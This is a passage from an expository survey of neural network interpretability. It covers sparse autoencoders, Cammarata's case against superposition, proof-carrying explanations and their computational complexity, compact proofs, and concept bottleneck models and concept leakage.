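The columns of W₂ are the dictionary entries, and fᵢ is how much of entry i the autoencoder uses. The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing h, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. The entries must have a fixed length, because otherwise making them longer and f smaller would avoid the penalty.

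In the 120° example, the second feature alone produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). Building these from entries along the two axes takes 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, so f sums to 1.37. With an entry in the feature's own direction, the sum is only 1, so the penalty favours the true features.

But the loss doesn't always favour the network's own features. When the first and second features are both active, h is (0.5, 0.87), and their separate entries make f add up to 2. A fourth entry pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87) would lower the sum to 1. If the pair is common enough, adding this entry can lower the loss of an autoencoder with a larger dictionary, even though the original network has only three features. This happens because the loss favours short descriptions, whether or not they correspond to anything the network uses.

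Still, sparse autoencoders revealed features that inspecting neurons had missed. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much more interpretable than the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1. It found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set already known from single neurons. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features.

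Readable features are weaker evidence than they seem, since similar ones can turn up in networks with random weights. The reconstructions also lose a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq noted that most papers hide this by reporting the loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. A researcher who understands the reconstruction may therefore still miss much of what the original model does.

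### Cammarata's case against superposition

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without a sparse autoencoder.

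The original researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. In the main experiment, Cammarata retrained the network with the same number of neurons and the same training data, but added architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. After this, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, it should have stayed that way. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones used separate neurons for specific cars, but even the small networks did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

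Cammarata also reinterprets the original examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both. *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

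For language models, the essay sets new estimates beside two from 2023:

| Source of the estimate | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | One-layer language model | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| OpenAI project that Cammarata started, 2023 | GPT-2 | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable on the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

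Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. The 1.7% are neurons for which a short written explanation accounted for more than half the variation in activation. That is a much stricter test than having one main function, and the models and tools also differ, so the table doesn't show that neurons became 50 times more interpretable.

Cammarata calls most of the remaining polysemanticity recursive generalization, meaning that a neuron starts responding to related things as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

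The essay is framed as an informal working hypothesis, and Cammarata describes the Qwen3-32B audits as preliminary. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. About 97% of the strong activations in small samples that Cammarata examined closely were not arbitrary mixtures.

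*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, tested such claims by intervening on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of one). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

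They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text has little in common with what most neurons detect. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate its strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture much of what these neurons contribute when strongly active.

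### Replies to the essay

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports his objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton's figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since researchers could know the main function of most neurons and still be far from knowing how they work together.

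The number of neurons behind a single prediction shows how large that gap may be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a list of 286,000 would hardly explain why the model chose one word.

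The same study found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B itself looks less sparse when the count includes the neurons it uses for every token, which the companion paper had left untouched. The share of neurons needed is then 12%, compared with about 8% of the expert neurons alone. Bushnaq's complaint about sparse autoencoders applies here too, because nobody can judge whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small without knowing how much extra training would make up the difference.

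Other researchers accept Cammarata's view of neurons but think superposition occurs elsewhere. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where much more compression is needed, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

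If Linsefors is right, clean neurons don't guarantee clean circuits. Two months before the essay, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) explained why. Even if we had a perfect list of features, they would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. Some apparent connections between them would then be side effects of sharing space, like the −0.5 readings in the 120° example. Someone reading the weights could mistake these connections for part of the algorithm.

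Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption behind superposition and sparse autoencoders that each feature corresponds to a direction. Hewitt trained a vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one feature, a greater strength should have meant more of the same feature. However, Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the experiment shows what a network can do with unusual activations, not what it normally does.

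### What would separate the two accounts

Many people still believe in superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues say that ample evidence supports it, but note that no principled account explains why it arises. A neuron can respond to several things under both Cammarata's account and superposition, so finding more such neurons won't show which is right. But the two accounts differ on what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which things share a neuron, and what happens when those things occur together.

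A neuron in a transformer always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that served two unrelated features should usually add some of both. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It added the word "John" both times, although it had looked polysemantic before they examined its output. These results count against superposition in the neurons but leave open superposition in the residual stream.

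Another test is to retrain the network from different random starting weights. If superposition is at work, the retrained networks should often combine different things in one neuron. In the 120° example, rotating all three directions together leaves every reading unchanged, so nothing determines which features share a unit. If Cammarata is right, the things that share a neuron should be related every time, and saved copies of the network from earlier in training should show one developing from the other. The people judging whether things are related would need to work blind and rate random pairs as well, because people can find a link between almost any two things once they know they are supposed to.

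Researchers can test for interference directly by showing the network two unrelated things that share neurons. Superposition predicts that the network will detect each one less well than it does alone, as when two readings of 1 fall to 0.5. Ordinary generalisation gives no reason to expect this particular loss. For cases like the car feature among the dog neurons, researchers can also erase the combination and check whether later layers can still detect the car. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

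## Explanations that carry a proof

Testing a circuit or a neuron on some inputs does not guarantee how it behaves on others, so researchers in formal explainability want an explanation to come with a proof that it holds for every input in a stated set.

Their basic explanation is the sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. If income and debt form a sufficient reason for refusing a loan, the bank's network would refuse anyone with the same income and debt. Like a counterfactual explanation, this claim has a clear standard of correctness, and a single counterexample refutes it.

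All the inputs together are always sufficient, so researchers look for a minimal reason, which stops being sufficient if they free any one of its inputs. Take f = (x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃), whose output at (1, 1, 1) is 1:

| Inputs fixed at 1 | Can the others make the output 0? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | No | Yes |
| x₁ and x₃ | No | Yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | Yes, if x₁ = 0 | No |
| x₁ only | Yes, if x₂ = x₃ = 0 | No |

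Both {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are minimal, so a proved explanation need not be unique. A minimal explanation also need not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for which x₁ alone is one minimal explanation and {x₂, x₃} is another.

If a sufficient reason for a refusal leaves out the applicant's sex, an auditor can conclude that changing the sex alone could not have altered the decision. Even if a minimal reason includes sex, changing it might have made no difference. In the example, x₂ belongs to a minimal reason, yet switching it off leaves the output at 1.

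### How a verifier checks a reason

A program called a verifier can check whether a reason is sufficient. Suppose a network computes f with a single ReLU unit, where z = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, and answers "yes" if the activation is above ½. To check {x₁, x₂}, the verifier sets both to 1 and lets x₃ take any value from 0 to 1. Then z lies between 1 and 2, so the answer is always "yes". If the verifier fixes only x₁, there is a counterexample at (1, 0, 0), where z is 0 and the answer is "no".

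In a deeper network, the verifier computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide. If two units both copy x and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each copy, from 0 to 1, will put the result between −1 and 1. A proof based on such ranges is still valid, but if the check fails, the claim may still be true.

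An exact verifier can avoid this by checking the case where a ReLU unit is on separately from the case where it is off. Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. Verifiers rule out many cases at once, but large networks are still hard to verify this way.

Finding a minimal reason takes many such checks. The usual method starts with every input fixed and tries freeing them one by one, leaving each input free if those still fixed are sufficient. A picture of 50 × 50 pixels takes 2,500 checks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that the program VeriX took longer on larger pictures because it makes one check per pixel.

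As in circuit discovery, the order of the checks affects the result, because either x₂ or x₃ can be free at (1, 1, 1), but not both. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

Their own method puts an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and frees a whole group of pixels if their limits add up to less than the winning class's lead. If the lead is 5 and four pixels can each contribute at most 1, their total is at most 4, so the method can free all four at once. The method produced proved explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where exact methods take too long. The limits may overestimate a pixel's effect, so the explanation may keep pixels it doesn't need.

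*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the network instead. The method merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the possible error, so that any reason sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method enlarges the small network and tries again.

Both methods usually let the free pixels vary only within a small range around their actual values, so the proof doesn't cover what would happen if a black pixel turned white.

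### How hard the search can get

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem solvable in polynomial time stays manageable at larger sizes, because the time grows like a fixed power of the size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

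The main results come from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

| What someone wants to find | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest sufficient reason for one decision | NP-hard, even with one hidden layer | Adolfi and colleagues |
| A circuit below a given size that matches the network on one input | NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP) | Adolfi and colleagues |
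| A circuit below a given size that matches it on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
| A circuit that matches it on one input, with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Adolfi and colleagues |
| A minimal set of inputs that usually settles the output, averaged over a fixed dataset | Polynomial time | Bassan, Huang and Katz |

A circuit that works for every input is harder to find because the search has two levels. Someone has to find candidate circuits and, for each one, check that no input makes it fail. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallower or the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest.

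The easy circuit problem needs few checks. We can list the neurons and remove them one at a time from the front. The network works with all its neurons and fails with none, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten checks. But the remaining circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ordinary circuit discovery often solves only this easy problem, which would explain why its circuits can be larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

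The hardness results apply only to the worst case. They mean any fast algorithm will fail on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones people train. The polynomial-time results hold for every network of the kind studied. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the experimental evidence so far suggests they don't.

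### Circuits with guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits with proofs. The verifier takes the network and a candidate circuit, feeds both the same input, and tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search removes a part only if the proof still succeeds without it.

Each circuit covers three example pictures and every picture that differs from one of them by no more than a set amount in any pixel. That limit ranges from 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the task. The circuit's parts are neurons in the handwritten-digit task. In the other tasks they are filters, which scan a picture for a pattern. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but tested only the three pictures themselves, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits also held for the nearby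 pictures.

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary search: average size, share that held nearby | Search with proofs: average size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 parts, 9.5% | 6.8 parts, 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 parts, 19.2% | 15.8 parts, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 parts, 27.6% | 29.6 parts, 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 parts, 46.5% | 19.2 parts, 50 minutes |

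The ordinary search took less than a second on every task. Its failures are striking because the proved circuits needed only a few more parts. But for the three classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the correct class's score, so the circuit may still pick a different class from the network. A separate experiment on digits did test whether the correct class stayed ahead of its closest rival, and 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

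A stronger guarantee can require a circuit so large that it explains very little. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel in the digit images vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proved circuit grew to about 29 of the 31 neurons. None of the ordinary circuits held over that range.

They also certified circuits against changes in the values that replace the parts of the network left out of the circuit. Researchers often set these values to zero or to an average, and a circuit may match the network only with that choice. The guarantee covers all the values those parts can take for a whole region of inputs. On CIFAR-10 this took about 90 minutes per circuit. The circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, though those found without proofs were almost as large.

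A circuit proved faithful can still contain parts it doesn't need. Suppose one part of a network carries x₂, two others each carry x₁, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the three are on. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the x₂ part, which gives the right output by itself. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search can't leave unneeded parts if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions under which certifying both the inputs and the replacement values guarantees that property.

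### Compact proofs

A proof can also test whether researchers have understood a network. Running a network on every input in a finite set proves how accurate it is on that set. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes that knowing how the network works should allow a shorter proof.

They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformers paid more attention to larger numbers and copied whichever number received the most. An increase of 1 multiplied the attention a number received by about 3.4. The researchers then wrote proofs that used more or less of this account:

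| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's separate paths one by one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what attention and copying do | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is shorter because it only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs related to a sequence, it must be right on that sequence too.

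The shortest proof guarantees a lower accuracy because its account of the mechanism isn't exact, and the proof must assume the worst case wherever something is unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. This makes the bound an imperfect measure of how faithful an explanation is to the model's internal steps. A weak bound may also reflect a clumsy proof, since leaving out one algebraic trick cut the proved accuracy from 70% to 35% with about the same amount of computation.

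Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks. Suppose 100 parts each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are independent and have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 0.1. But unless someone can show why they cancel, a proof must allow for a sum as large as 1, which later layers can magnify.

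The method has since helped expose mistaken interpretations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn operations such as adding hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand such networks but had missed much of their internal structure. Proofs supported a new explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation.

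Researchers had to write those proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for several layers. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most the layer could stretch it, then adds any new error:

new bound = K · old bound + error at this layer

If each layer can triple an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to almost 200 after nine layers. The resulting bounds are too loose to be useful for a whole model, though they are useful for a single layer of neurons. So no one has yet used compact proofs to verify an explanation of a complete language model.

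### What a proof about pixels tells people

Someone who learns that 300 pixels guarantee the label "7" may still not know whether the network detects a stroke, a corner or a scratch on the paper. Bassan, Huang and Katz also report a common criticism that strict sufficient reasons can be too large to be informative. The objection is serious because a list of every pixel would satisfy the definition without explaining the label.

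Defenders of formal explanation reply that people ask what was enough to produce a decision, and a sufficient reason at least answers that question. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite studies in which such explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour better than attributions did. However, Anchors, one of the methods used in these studies, finds its reasons by sampling and doesn't prove them. The studies therefore support this form of explanation more than they support the need for a proof.

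Another option is to relax the guarantee, so that fixing the chosen inputs preserves the output with, say, 95% probability instead of certainty. This can shorten the explanation, but it complicates the search because fixing more inputs may lower the probability. For example, "x₁ or x₂" is 1 at (0, 1). If both inputs are random, the output is 1 three quarters of the time, but if x₁ is fixed at 0, it is 1 only half the time. Finding a minimal explanation of this kind for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees.

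The most direct reply is to prove claims about features that people have named instead of about pixels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to prove limits on how far sparse autoencoders can depart from GPT-2's activations when a sentence is reworded. They also proved limits for transcoders, which imitate the calculation in a layer of neurons. The possible errors were substantial in every layer and generally larger in later ones. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce its worst errors lowered its proved limit by about 90%.

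Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 after rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. This is plausible, though a synonym can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case the features should change.

These proofs cover one layer at a time, and sampled rewordings determine the region covered at each layer. Ladner and Althoff cannot yet link the layers into a proof for the whole model. The proofs also do not cover the feature names, because a language model produces those by summarising the texts on which each feature is active.

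## Models built from concepts that people supply

Researchers may give the wrong names to features after training, and a proof about the features doesn't correct the names. Experts can instead choose the vocabulary before training, so that the model has to use terms they already understand. These terms then serve as both the explanation and the domain knowledge.

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about bail or medical treatment call for models that people can read directly. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know, such as a rule that the output must never fall as a certain input rises.

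### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin mainly objects to explaining a model with a second, simpler model built to imitate it. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original on 90% of decisions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is among them.

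Even a model that reproduces another model's outputs may use different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Conditional filling can cause the same mistake by crediting an input that the function never uses.

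This argument doesn't cover every explanation. A proved sufficient reason is true of the original network, though it accounts for only part of the network's behaviour. Rudin objects that such explanations, even when correct, may leave out too much. In one example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog, and neither showed how the network used those parts.

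Rudin also calls it a myth that accurate models have to be opaque. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
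4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype each piece 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). CORELS keeps its list short by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of errors.

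COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. The set of all such models is called the Rashomon set. Her argument is plausible for tables of meaningful measurements, where she found that simple and complex methods often perform alike. But it is a conjecture, and even when a readable model exists, finding it can be computationally hard.

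For images, Rudin's example is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so people can see which parts it matched but not why it counted them as alike.

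Language models are even harder to make interpretable. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they acknowledge that there are no known interpretable designs for language models, so explaining a model after training is often the only option.

### Concept bottleneck models

A less drastic approach keeps the neural network but sends its decision through concepts that experts have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts:

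ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is a list of concept scores and ŷ is the prediction. For a knee X-ray, the scores might describe bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and the prediction is the severity of arthritis. The second part, f, never receives the X-ray itself.

Training requires examples labelled with both the true concepts c and the right answer y. The joint version of the method minimises this loss, summed over the examples:

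loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. Sequential training first fits g to the concepts, then fits f to the scores from g. Independent training fits f to the true concepts and connects it to g only afterwards.

A user corrects a concept's score by overwriting it and running f again. Suppose f computes severity as 1.2 times the spur score plus 0.8 times the narrowing score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the severity is 1.08 + 0.40 = 1.48. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the severity drops to 0.40. Activation patching also overwrites numbers inside a network, but with concept scores the user knows in advance what each number is supposed to mean.

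Koh and colleagues tested the method on about 36,000 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | X-rays: root mean square error on a 0–3 scale | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

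Using the concepts thus did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. The researchers simulated an expert's corrections by looking up the true concept values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

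Replacing the concept scores with their true values can also increase a model's error. This happened to a slight degree with X-rays when the researchers gave the concepts too little weight in the joint loss, because the second part of the model had learned to use the scores with their errors.

The bottleneck also acted as a useful inductive bias. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird onto a background that was paired with its species during training but not during testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds in training, and the background predicted attributes less reliably than it predicted species.

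However, a concept bottleneck makes at most half of the model readable, because g is still a deep network. For the birds, f was a single linear layer that people could inspect, but for the X-rays it was a small three-layer network. When the researchers replaced that network with a linear layer, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### Concept leakage

A concept score may contain more information than its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised this concern early, finding that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This result relied on saliency maps, which can mislead.

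Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran a more direct test. Using handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s among them, they trained g to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained f to predict from these scores whether the digit was odd. Neither concept was true of any digit, so f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

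This happened because the scores are probabilities. For example, g might give a 9 a 2% chance of being a 4, but a 0 only a 0.1% chance, because a 0 looks less like a 4. The second part, f, can learn to use such differences. Nobody had trained g to tell odd from even, since its training had finished before f's began.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores ĉ give about the label y beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c give:

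I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. In the digit experiment, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd. Predictions from the scores are right 69% of the time, so at most 0.89 bits remain once the scores are known, and the scores leak at least 0.11 bits. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead measures leakage by comparing how well simple classifiers predict the label from the learned scores and from the true concepts.

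Leakage can make a readable model misleading. If a model for Parkinson's disease relies heavily on a score called "increased tremors", a doctor may conclude that tremors predict the disease, when the score owes its usefulness to something else. Rounding the scores to yes or no helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the data. (Concepts can also acquire the wrong meaning when a network learns them from logical rules.)

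The problem gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent properties held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knew the true values of those two properties could rank a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The model reached 99.9%, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third property.

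In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3%. To keep the second model correctable, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that penalised wrong answers after every concept had been set to its true value. Correcting its concepts then improved its accuracy, and its concept scores were almost as good as those of the model designed to avoid leakage.

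The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting weights. Without the extra loss term, the average was only 2.0.

These results are good evidence that leakage need not prevent corrections. But the gain from 47.6% to 73.3% depends on 500 units that nobody has named. That may not matter to a birdwatcher, but an auditor checking for a forbidden influence would have to work out what those units do. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't explain everything either if its concepts are incomplete. This seems to understate the difference, because the named concepts in such a model would at least account for the step from concepts to prediction.

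Newer methods avoid labelling concepts by hand. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, scores each picture on each concept. The knowledge then comes from other networks instead of an expert. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, and that the approach may not work in specialised fields where those networks have little knowledge.

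### Readable circuits without supplied concepts

OpenAI has tried to make language models easier to interpret without giving them a list of concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose training forces most of the weights to be zero. Each zero weight removes one direct connection between units, so researchers have fewer paths to follow.

For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit's units while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired the model's performance on that task.

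A weight's meaning usually depends on the rest of the network, but sparsity seems to reduce this dependence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. But people still have to work out what the units mean, and the sparse models retain only some of the ability of dense ones.

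OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which convert activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. A researcher could then study the sparse model to learn about the dense model that people use, but Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here too. The bridges let researchers swap layers between the two models and check that the combination still predicts text well. This is a stricter test than comparing final outputs, but two layers can still produce matching results by different steps.

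### Training on explanations

Experts can also supply knowledge by marking an explanation as wrong. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, presents a method called "Right for the Right Reasons". The expert sets A_nd to 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

− Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

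The first term penalises wrong answers. In it, ŷ_nk is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y_nk is 1 for the right class. The second term grows when a small change to a marked input would change the sum of the log probabilities. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

In the pneumonia example, a doctor could mark asthma as irrelevant. The network would then be less likely to predict a lower risk for patients because they have asthma, but it would not learn that asthma raises the risk.

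Ross tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a shade of 180. In the test pictures, the shades were random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network got about 96% of the test pictures right, the same as it did on ordinary digits.

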